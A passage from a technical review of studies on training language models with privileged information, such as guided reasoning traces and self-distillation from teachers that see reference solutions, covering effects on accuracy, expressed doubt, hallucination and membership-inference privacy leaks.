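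In Peng and colleagues' most dramatic result, Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME problems after training on guided reasoning. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the guidance, because the training requests came from a public chat site and included little comparable mathematics, and there was no AIME score for a student trained on unguided reasoning about the same requests. Peng and colleagues did compare the two on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, using a smaller dataset. Guided reasoning scored 44.0 and ordinary reasoning scored 45.2. Fine-tuning can also lower a model's accuracy without any guide. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B dropped from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on its own unguided solutions, and guided solutions lowered its accuracy by only another 1.2 points.

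Researchers still train on reasoning written backwards from answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a separate model to write such reasoning, keeps a trace only if the student model can reach the correct answer from it, and mixes in solutions that the student found unaided. This check would probably not remove a trace that states the answer near the start, since the student can easily copy the answer.

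### Answers written with a full solution in view

A model given a complete solution has much less left to work out than one given only the final answer. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts and had it answer them with varying amounts of help. The fullest guide was a correct solution with all the reasoning behind it. A weaker guide kept only the final write-up, about 640 tokens long. Another was an answer the model had written itself while looking at the full solution. The researchers counted the uses of ten words that often signal uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The last column below shows these counts divided by the length of the answers.

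| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

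Including the final write-up in the prompt made the model far more accurate but hardly changed how it wrote. Its answers shrank to a seventh of their usual length only when the prompt also contained the reasoning.

One of the training problems is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a 9-by-9 board so that none attacks another and all stand on the same colour. The squares of each colour fall into two separate blocks. For the colour of the corner squares, odd rows meet odd columns and even rows meet even columns, so the rooks in each block can be counted independently. The unguided answer brings up inclusion–exclusion, expresses doubt about the formula, tries another approach and eventually reaches the blocks. The guided answer reaches them directly. Both arrive at 40,320. The guided answer still opens with "Hmm, okay, let's break this down step by step", as though the model were starting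 from nothing.

Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested it on four sets of competition problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 unguided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 guided answers | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on the unguided answers made little difference, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the losses in the bottom row. Wrong answers did not cause them either, because the training data contained none.

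The same model gained 2.8 points on MATH-500 when Lee and colleagues trained it on solutions written with the final answer visible. The two groups' scores aren't directly comparable, since they measured 92.2% and 79.6% for the same model before any training. Still, Lee and colleagues' guided data produced a modest gain, while the other group's produced a loss of 27 points. A plausible reason is that a writer who knows only the final answer still has to work out how to reach it, while a writer with a full solution can copy the steps.

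### Is the cause missing doubt or missing length?

The guided answers in this experiment were shorter and more confident than the unguided ones, and either difference could have hurt the student. Kim and colleagues mainly blame the loss of expressions of uncertainty. The table gives some evidence that this loss was more than a side effect of brevity, because the guided answers contained only a third as many uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens. But it doesn't show that the loss lowers accuracy.

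To test that, Kim and colleagues penalised the same ten words during reinforcement learning with GRPO, lowering the probability of each one whenever the model wrote it, even if the answer was correct. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate. This is evidence that discouraging doubt does harm, but it comes from a different kind of training, and the answers changed in length as well as confidence. The drop in accuracy was also smaller than the one they saw when an informed teacher scored the student's attempts.

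In a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used supervised training without showing the models a solution. They told each of five models to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt" and trained it on 800 of the correct answers it gave under that instruction. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The other three models, which started below 17%, also got worse. The test has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop of six problems could be partly chance. The larger model's drop of eleven is harder to explain that way.

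Training on confident answers can therefore make the student less accurate even when the writer of those answers had no privileged information. A writer may produce such answers because it can see the solution or because it was instructed to. However, answers that express no doubt are also likely to be shorter, and the study did not compare them with equally short answers that expressed doubt.

Adding the words gives better evidence that they themselves matter. In the same study, Kim and colleagues took wrong answers from two models that rarely express doubt in their answers, cut the answers off partway, and let the models continue. Inserting a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to the right answer in around 15% of cases. When the researchers cut the answers off nine tenths of the way through and inserted nothing, the models almost never reached the right answer. The phrase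 doesn't identify the error, so its benefit must come from the checking it prompts.

Most doubts are unnecessary. Among four reasoning models, between 16% and 37% of the corrections that began without a visible error concerned reasoning that was actually wrong. A writer that can see the solution does not need the unnecessary ones, and prompting does not easily reproduce them. Kim and colleagues asked the guided writer to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its answers grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, still less than a quarter of the unguided length. They contained about 10 uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens, fairly close to the unguided rate of 14. When the researchers gave the same instruction to an informed teacher that scored the student's own attempts, the student still lost much of its accuracy.

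Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length most directly. Their guided solutions had a median length of about 18,000 characters, and the unguided ones about 25,000. They shortened each unguided solution to match its guided counterpart while keeping the correct answer. The student trained on these scored 95.0% on MATH-500, as well as with the full versions, so length was not the cause in their experiment. At test time, the guided student wrote longer answers than the unguided one and failed to finish 7.4% of the problems within the limit, compared with 0.4% for the unguided student.

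That control covers answers shortened by about a quarter. Kim and colleagues' guided answers were 86% shorter, and a student trained on them might learn to stop too soon. Training on unguided answers of about 1,900 tokens would help settle this, but they did not run that comparison. The effect of length is also hard to separate in principle from the effect of removing doubt. In "Maybe 1 and 6? No, that gives 7", the word "maybe" introduces an attempt, and an editor who removes the doubt will usually remove the attempt too, which shortens the answer.

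### Facts the student does not know

Facts about the world, unlike the steps of a mathematical solution, can't be worked out from the question. Suppose someone writing training answers looks up where an obscure novelist was born, and the finished example contains only the question and the name of the town. A student model that already knows the town gets practice in recalling it, but one that doesn't gets practice in naming a town without knowing the answer.

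John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for answering whether or not it knows the answer, because the person writing the examples doesn't know which facts the model has stored. Writing "I don't know" where the model does know the answer teaches it to withhold what it knows. Schulman's argument fits the averaging result for informed teachers. A student that can't tell novelists apart cannot learn which town each one comes from, but it still learns to answer confidently because every example is written that way.

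Two studies from 2024 supported the general idea. Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers that fine-tuning supplied for unfamiliar examples. If those answers were "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to say so. Gekhman and colleagues found that as a model gradually learned facts that were new to it, it began to make mistakes about facts it had known before. *PRISM* (2026) adds that training on poorly remembered facts can lead a model to give generic, plausible answers even when it has the specific one stored.

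In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the second experiment with newer models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it could reliably answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions whose answers it had known before training. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

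Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether Schulman's argument explains the drop. If the cause is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows, the subject of the new facts should not matter. They taught the model invented facts about names that resembled real ones, such as the fictional city of "Bergadena", and it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. They conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb the model's stored information about similar things.

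This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't address much of Schulman's argument. The test used questions the model could answer before training, whereas Schulman was concerned with whether a model admits that it cannot answer a question or makes something up. The same model could both forget answers it once knew and make up ones it never knew.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied something closer to that concern. They took 3,468 ordinary training conversations written by volunteers and split each answer into individual claims. For every claim that needed factual knowledge, they asked the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five questions and sampled two answers to each. The model could not consistently recall about a fifth of these claims, so another model rewrote the training answers without them. If too little was left to answer the original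 question, the rewriting model could replace the answer with a refusal.

They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on the original answers scored 34.1 for factual accuracy, and the model trained on the rewritten answers scored 76.4. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because a refusal counts as fully accurate. The first model refused 4 requests and the second refused 252, which accounts for 50 of the second model's 76 points. In the biographies the models wrote, the share of claims supported by the evidence was 36% for the first model and 56% for the second, but the number of supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

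Refusing is often the right response, and Becker and colleagues report that the refusals were almost entirely about subjects on which the ordinarily trained model made things up. But the rewritten data could contain refusals, so the student may have learnt to refuse from those examples as well as from the absence of unknown claims. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data and report that this reproduced the effect of unknown claims on hallucination.

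Having the student write its own training answers does not solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues used an earlier method that replaces the human answers with the untrained model's own, the biography score was 33.4, no better than with the human answers. The untrained model also makes things up, and fine-tuning on its inventions reinforces this. When they kept only the model's claims that Wikipedia supported, the score rose to 39.9, with just 6 refusals. This suggests that most of the jump to 76.4 came from learning when not to answer.

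### Answers about a document that is no longer there

Developers often make training data by having a model write questions and answers based on a document. If they later remove the document, the answers can refer to something the student model never sees. For example, the question might be "What caused the delay?" and the answer "According to the report, the contractor ran out of steel." Without the report, the student cannot tell which delay the question is about or what caused it.

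As with the missing reference solution, the student can learn the recurring phrase "according to the report" and then make up the report's contents. A developer can search for such phrases and remove them, but this leaves an unattributed statement that the contractor ran out of steel, which the student still has no way of knowing.

Even when no document is involved, models can write about things the reader hasn't been shown. Early in STaR's training, Zelikman and colleagues noticed that GPT-J sometimes answered general questions as if they were about a particular person. For example, it wrote about "the king's castle" and how safe he felt there instead of explaining that castles are places where kings feel safe.

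Published counts of references to missing documents are hard to find, so it is unclear how common they are in these datasets or how often students repeat them. The closest measurement comes from Lee and colleagues, who showed Qwen3-8B a reference program and asked for reasoning that leads to it. In 13.0% of cases, the reasoning repeated a fragment of the program word for word near the start, compared with 1.3% when the model had not seen the program. A student trained on the guided reasoning solved 58.8% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 68.3% for a student trained on unguided reasoning, although all the training programs had passed their tests. These figures show how much of a hidden text can end up in training data, but they do not measure how often the student later refers to one.

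The mismatch is much smaller if the student can look the documents up. *Search-RSI* (2026) trains an agent that answers questions by following a chain of searches. When the agent fails a task repeatedly, it tries again with a hint about which links in the chain to follow, and in what order. The hint never contains the answer, so the agent still has to retrieve the information at each step. The developers keep the successful attempts, delete the hint and train the agent on the result, which improves it. Retrying without a hint rarely succeeded and added little, and a hint taken from another task gave no improvement. Every fact in the training examples comes from material the agent can search for again at deployment, so the only help it loses is the plan for the search.

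## What does a model learn from a teacher that sees the answer and scores its attempts?

In on-policy self-distillation, the student trains on its own attempts, and the solution affects only the teacher's scores. This avoids an obvious fault of training on guided answers. Students trained this way have improved quickly on some tasks, but on others they have cited solutions that do not exist or stopped reasoning too soon.

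### The training loop

Zhao and colleagues repeat four steps for each batch of 32 problems:

1. The student receives a bare problem and writes one attempt, which the program cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the worked solution and the student's attempt. In a single pass, it gives a probability for every item in the vocabulary at every position in the attempt.
3. The program compares these with the student's own probabilities at the same positions.
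4. The optimiser changes the student's parameters to shrink the difference. The teacher keeps the parameters that the student had before training.

For an attempt of N tokens, the loss is

(1/N) × Σₙ Σᵥ min( P_T(v) × ln [P_T(v) / P_S(v)], τ ),

where n runs over the positions in the attempt and v over the vocabulary. Without the cap τ, the inner sum would be the forward KL divergence. The vocabulary has about 150,000 items, as Robert and Qader note, so a single attempt can yield some 150 million comparisons. In GRPO, it yields one reward.

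The cap is there because the teacher's and student's predictions differ most at words with no mathematical content. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average divergence was 0.85 at style words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", and 0.14 at mathematical terms. Without a cap, the style words dominated the training signal and the model's accuracy fell.

The loss does not depend on whether the attempt is correct. As Yang and colleagues point out, training can raise the probability of tokens in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer, because the informed teacher favours them. It can also lower the probability of tokens that led to a correct answer.

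### Feedback in place of a solution

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced a closely related method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). It suits tasks such as programming, where a failed attempt produces more information than a fail mark. If the student's program crashes, the teacher's prompt includes the error message, such as a division by zero on line 73, and the teacher then scores that program.

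In one example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The user replies, "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the same model lowers the probabilities of the few tokens in its earlier answer that caused the mistake and leaves the rest roughly unchanged, even though it hasn't seen a corrected program.

SDPO differs from GRPO in giving each token in an attempt its own advantage, rather than the same one for all of them. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. In the earlier quadratic example, the advantage of "1" is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and that of "2" is about +0.6.

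Feedback in SDPO can be an error message, but many tasks return only right or wrong. For those, the feedback is a successful attempt by the student at the same problem, which is the attempt being scored if that one was correct and another attempt if it wasn't. The teacher therefore often sees a solution, but the student wrote it unaided, so it contains nothing the student couldn't have produced itself. Hübotter and colleagues also let the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, while Zhao and colleagues freeze them.

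### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on 90 problems, 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The table gives average accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning used the same problems with their written solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
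|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The smallest model improved substantially. For the other two, the size of the gain depends largely on which column of results is used. The "best" figures take the highest score on each test from several points in training, which overstates the performance of both methods. At step 100, the 4-billion-parameter model had gained 0.2 points. Zhao and colleagues warn that training beyond 100 steps can make performance collapse.

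Self-distillation needed far less text from the student than GRPO did. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The saving in computation is smaller, because the teacher also has to process every attempt. Robert and Qader cite timings on the 8-billion-parameter model, at an equalised budget, of 20.6 seconds for a self-distillation step and 11.2 for a GRPO step. The comparison also put GRPO at a disadvantage, because within 100 steps, more than half of its batches each contained only identical rewards, which gave the student no training signal.

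SDPO's gains were larger. On undergraduate chemistry questions, Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to raise Qwen3-8B from 41.2% to 80.9% in five hours of training, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 74.5%. Olmo3-7B-Instruct went from 22.8% to 80.0% with SDPO, compared with 57.5% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. GRPO did better in biology with both models, and in choosing the right software tool with one of them.

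### Citing a solution that is not there

The leakage that Yang and colleagues found affected their model's reasoning as well as its wording. The question was about the average of some prices, and the model took the number of prices for its calculation from a reference solution it had imagined. It reasoned that since the reference solution used nine values, "I will assume the sample has 9 prices". It later objected that "the reference solution says 'No'".

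Yang and colleagues also tested whether narrowing what the student copied would stop the rise in such citations. Training the student only towards the teacher's most probable token at each position produced the most citations. Applying the loss only to the student's own most probable token produced the fewest, but the number still rose. This order suggests the student picks up the teacher's phrases, since training on the teacher's top choice copies its wording most literally, but it doesn't rule out memorised solutions.

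The fall in accuracy that accompanied the citations may have had another cause, since a model that merely stopped checking its work would also lose accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' final comparison, the self-distilled model still scores a point above the untrained one. That is consistent with the fall if the score comes from near the peak at 10 to 20 steps.

Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *CEPO* on smaller models of the same family, which answer questions about images. Each figure is an average over five tests, three of which appear in both studies in some form.

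| Model and study | Before training | Self-distillation | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Yang and colleagues | 51.5% | 52.5% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Heakl and colleagues | 39.7% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Heakl and colleagues | 58.4% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 57.4% |

Heakl and colleagues read the losses as confirmation of leakage, but they did not count citations of absent answers, and their results allow other explanations. GRPO also left the 4-billion-parameter model slightly worse than before, even though no model sees the answer during GRPO, so training on this data may have hurt that model regardless of the method. The smallest model's loss of nearly five points is harder to explain this way, because GRPO improved that model.

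Heakl and colleagues also did not closely replicate Yang and colleagues' setup. Yang and colleagues used 123,000 problems and gave the teacher complete reasoning from a much larger model. Heakl and colleagues used 3,000 geometry problems, gave the teacher only the final answer, and asked for brief reasoning. They also updated the teacher at every step, so it could not keep the student near a fixed starting point. Zhao and colleagues froze their teacher because they found this made training more stable, and Kim and colleagues found that a frozen teacher performed better. Updating the teacher may have contributed as much to the losses as including the answer in its prompt.

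### Models that reason at length

The clearest evidence of harm comes from models in thinking mode, which write a long reasoning trace before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt. They tested the models on the same three competitions as Zhao and colleagues, with 16 attempts at each problem.

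| Thinking model | Before | After | Change in points, before rounding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −6.4 | −9.5 to −3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −5.7 | −8.8 to −2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.8 | −9.0 to −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −3.7 | −6.5 to −1.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −0.8 | −2.8 to +1.1 |

The drop for OLMo is within the range of chance, but the other four drops are not. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

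Zhao and colleagues had improved the smallest of these models by 5.4 points at step 100, on the same tests. The studies differ in divergence measure and training length, but the most telling difference is that Zhao and colleagues switched thinking mode off while the student wrote its training attempts, and on again for the test. Kaur and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy stayed at 59.0% when it trained with thinking off and fell to 53.2% when it trained with thinking on. Training on short, direct answers presumably changes the long traces only indirectly, through shared parameters. Switching thinking off prevented the drop but did not improve the model, and Zhao and colleagues found roughly the same for that model at step 100.

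Kaur and colleagues then changed the teacher to test whether the solution or the scoring was at fault. When Qwen3-8B scored Qwen3-1.7B's attempts without seeing solutions, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher had the solution in its prompt, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. The evidence that showing the teacher the solution does harm is stronger than the evidence that scoring without it helps. The two students differed by 4.2 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 6.5, while the interval for the 2-point gain just includes zero.

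The length limit on training attempts does not seem to explain the students' shorter answers, although attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens and test answers could run to 38,912. The uninformed teacher scored equally short attempts, and its student kept both its usual answer length and its accuracy.

An informed teacher does not always do harm. In *Leaky Students*, a study of privacy, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) used the same pair of models, training Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as a teacher that saw reference answers, again on mathematics problems from OpenThoughts. Their student gained 5.0 points on the 2024 AIME, whereas Kaur and colleagues' student lost 3.5 with an informed teacher. It is unclear which difference in training explains this. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between two runs of one model that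 differ only in their random seed.

The amount of help in the teacher's prompt also mattered. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the students stayed closer to their original accuracy and length. When it saw full solutions, the students' longest answers became about a fifth shorter. These students matched or beat the original models at limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but did worse when both could write 32,000 or more. A developer who tested only at the shorter limits would have missed the losses.

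With the solution in its prompt, the teacher wrote much shorter answers and still solved as many problems or more. The student learnt to write shorter answers too, but without the information that let the teacher do so without losing accuracy, much as the agent in the corridor learnt to walk without searching.

### Why an informed teacher discourages second thoughts

At some points in a reasoning trace, several next steps are possible. After "I need two numbers with product 24", the student might try 4 and 6, list all the factors, or look at the sum first. Kaur and colleagues call a position a fork when no token has a probability of 0.25 or more, and a lock when one token has more than 0.65. They used the teacher's probabilities to measure how common each was, with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt. For a thinking model, the full solution reduced the typical share of positions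 that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the share that were locks from 69% to 77%. The shares hardly changed for a model that had learnt to answer directly.

Words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" often mark these forks, so a teacher with nothing left to decide discourages them.

An informed teacher can discourage doubt even when the student is going wrong and the solution would reveal the error. Kaur and colleagues give an example from a problem about a circle tangent to two concentric circles, in which the student was heading for a wrong answer when it wrote "But wait". The informed teacher gave "But" about a seventh of the probability that the student gave it, and "wait" less than a hundredth. It favoured the words that followed, which dismissed the doubt. In another attempt, which ended correctly, the teacher made a "but" some 330,000 times less probable than the student had. An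 uninformed teacher supported such words. These are a few selected passages, so they don't show how common the effect is.

The trained students changed in the expected direction. The share of such words in Qwen3-1.7B's answers was 1.08% before training, 1.07% after training with the larger teacher when it had not seen solutions, and 0.85% after training with the same teacher when it had. "Wait" alone fell from 3.9 to 2.5 occurrences per thousand tokens.

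Across the five self-distilled models, the change was much smaller. Words that signal backtracking fell from 6.45 to 6.29 per thousand tokens, or about 2%, while average answer length fell by 21%. Nearly all of the decline in the total number of these words therefore came from shorter answers. It remains unclear whether accuracy falls because particular words are suppressed or because the student learns, more generally, to settle on an answer early. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the loss of forks causes the loss of accuracy.

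In the companion study by Kim and colleagues, models trained on answers without expressions of doubt also corrected themselves less often afterwards. This supports the idea that training on confident text weakens self-correction, though those models had no teacher that saw the answer.

Besides lowering average accuracy, losing forks can reduce the share of problems a model solves over repeated attempts. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but had lost its less common ways of solving others.

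### Where the method works

Kim and colleagues used SDPO on mathematics. Answers became shorter, as they had in chemistry, but accuracy fell. When the teacher's prompt included a full solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its accuracy on the 2024 AIME and about 15% on the easier AMC, while training with GRPO slightly improved its accuracy on both. Giving the teacher only the final write-up of the solution made the drops smaller but did not eliminate them.

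The length of the reasoning may partly explain the difference. A model that needs only a few lines to choose a tool or answer a factual chemistry question has few points where its reasoning could branch, so it has few branches to lose. *Denser ≠ Better*, another study that Robert and Qader review, found that distilling full reasoning helped with tool use, where traces are short, and hurt in mathematics and science, where they are long. Hübotter and colleagues' good results in chemistry suggest that the subject itself doesn't determine whether distillation helps.

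Kim and colleagues put more weight on task coverage, the variety of problems one model must handle. If coverage is narrow, the student can learn a few procedures that fit nearly every question, and it gains little from doubting which to use. But a student facing varied problems will often be confident in the wrong procedure, so it needs some way to notice. On this view, the chemistry results are good partly because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. Competition problems rarely resemble earlier ones so closely.

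A further experiment by Kaur and colleagues fits this account. They trained four models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. All four improved on new Countdown puzzles, by between 0.2 and 3.9 points. Their results on the three mathematics competitions were mixed, except that OLMo-7B-Think gained 2 to 3 points on both AIME exams without having trained on any competition problems.

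The effect of coverage is hard to isolate in these comparisons because chemistry and competition mathematics also differ in trace length and in how closely the test resembles the training data. A developer who sees rapid gains on a narrow task therefore has reason to test the model on other tasks before concluding that its reasoning has improved.

There is little evidence for the claim that instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long trace, are safer students. In the Countdown experiment, the two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points on average over all four tests, which is within the range of chance. The thinking model OLMo gained 1.6, which is outside that range. The models that Heakl and colleagues made worse were instruction-tuned, as was the model that Yang and colleagues found citing a solution that wasn't there. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with thinking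 mode off, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 25% to 23%, while GRPO taught it to write longer answers and improved its training score much faster. An instruction-tuned model has few forks to lose, which may protect it from one kind of harm, but it can still pick up the teacher's phrases and may not learn to reason at length.

### Traces of individual training records

Lu and colleagues tested whether an outsider who already has a problem and its reference solution can tell from the student that the pair was in the training data, even though only the teacher saw the solution. This is called membership inference. For example, a hospital could try to keep its doctors' notes private by showing them only to the teacher, training the student on the case descriptions, and releasing only the student. An outsider could not use membership inference to recover the notes, but could learn that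 a patient's record was in a particular collection, which can itself be sensitive.

Checking whether the student assigns unusually high probability to a reference solution barely helps to identify which solutions were used in training, because the student was never trained to reproduce that text. For Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics, this test scored a record from the training set above one from outside it only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

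Lu and colleagues' attack instead examines what the student writes. The attacker trains eight comparison models on similar data that excludes the target record, then has the student write eight answers with that record in its prompt. The attacker looks for tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than every comparison model does. In the mathematics experiment, these made up only 7% of tokens, so an average over whole answers hides them. The attacker therefore gives these tokens full weight and the rest only a little.

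Across 15 models trained by larger, informed teachers on mathematics, medical questions and programming, the attack ranked a training record above an outside one 87.5% of the time on average. For Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics, it identified 42% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker could see only the student's text, not its probabilities.

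Self-distilled students also leaked their records in the one case that Lu and colleagues tested. The attack was less accurate at every stage of training than it was against a student with an external teacher, but it became more accurate as training went on.

These results bear on the claim by Yang and colleagues that a student encodes a link between each problem and its solution. The student's parameters do retain something specific to each record. But the training records differed from the outside ones in their problems as well as their solutions, and the student had practised on the training problems. The attack also remained strong when the student wrote its answers without the solution in its prompt, dropping only from 92% to 88%. It may therefore be detecting familiarity with the problem more than knowledge of the solution.

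Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record and adds random noise to the updates. With this protection, the attack did no better than guessing, but the gain on the 2024 AIME fell from 5.0 points to 1.7, and the gains in medicine and programming almost disappeared.

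## How much of the gain comes from the hidden information itself?

When a student improves under a teacher that sees solutions, comparing it with the untrained model cannot show that it learned from the solutions, because the teacher and student usually differ in other ways too. When Zhao and colleagues improved Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, the teacher scored attempts with thinking mode on, while the student wrote them with thinking mode off. A worked solution also affects the teacher's style, even if it solves a different problem. The cap on the loss also changes what a student learns, whether or not the teacher sees solutions.

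Researchers separate these effects by repeating the training with a different teacher prompt.

| Control | What the teacher sees besides the problem | What an equally good student would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-free | Nothing | The solution added nothing |
| Shuffled | A solution to another problem | Any benefit came from seeing worked mathematics, not from this solution |
| Falsified | A wrong answer, or a solution with an error in it | The solution did not need to be correct |

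The reference-free control only works if the teacher and student differ in some other way. If they are the same model with the same prompt and thinking mode, their token probabilities are identical, so the loss is zero and the student never changes.

### What the solution does for the teacher

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) examined the role of the solution at four stages of self-distillation on mathematics: whether the teacher can use the solution, whether doing so improves its scores, whether the student learns from those scores, and whether the student applies what it learned when it works alone.

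To test the teacher, they chose problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts and had it try each four more times.

| Model size (parameters) | Problems | Correct with the problem only | Correct with another problem's solution | Correct with the right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 111 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| 4 billion | 44 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| 8 billion | 35 | 0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

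The shuffled solutions barely helped, so the benefit came from the content. But some of that benefit came from copying, since a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied solution. Fewer than half worked as derivations on their own.

The teacher was much worse at spotting mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal showed it the beginnings of student attempts, some still correct and some cut off after an error, and asked whether each was correct so far. Even when given the solution, it caught only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones. But when it continued from just after an error, it reached a valid solution in 75% to 89% of cases, compared with 49% to 66% without the solution. A teacher can do that by using the solution it was given to solve the problem again, without identifying where the student went wrong.

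In self-distillation the teacher never outputs a verdict, so Qiu and Agarwal also checked its token probabilities. These mostly differed from the student's about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. In another test, the student generated four short continuations from a point just before it had made an error. For the smallest model, picking the continuation with the highest probability under the informed teacher relative to the student led to a correct answer 63% of the time, against 57% for picking the one the student itself gave the highest probability. For the two larger models, using the teacher to pick made no reliable difference.

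### What the student gains

Qwen3 models are far better at mathematics with thinking mode on. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.3% across five math competitions with it on and 8.7% with it off. A student that writes with thinking off could therefore improve a lot just by imitating itself with thinking on. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage.

To test this, they had students write with thinking off under teachers with thinking on, and varied only whether the teacher saw the solution. At step 20, students whose teachers saw solutions led by 1 to 2 points. By step 100, students whose teachers did not see solutions scored higher in tests with thinking off, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. The 1.4-point gap could be chance.

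With thinking on during the test, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher the solution made little difference. The smallest student gained 5.3 points under a teacher that had the solution, close to the 5.4 that Zhao and colleagues reported. So the original gain was reproduced, but it doesn't seem to depend on the solution.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found much the same for Qwen3-8B. With a thinking teacher, the student's average on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 35.6% before training to 59.4% when the teacher saw solutions and 60.3% when it did not. After training on science questions, the averages were 60.7% with solutions and 60.8% without. The smaller students were a partial exception. After training on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter student did better on all three competitions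 when its teacher saw solutions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student did better on two of them. After training on science, however, the smallest student did better on all three science tests when its teacher did not see solutions.

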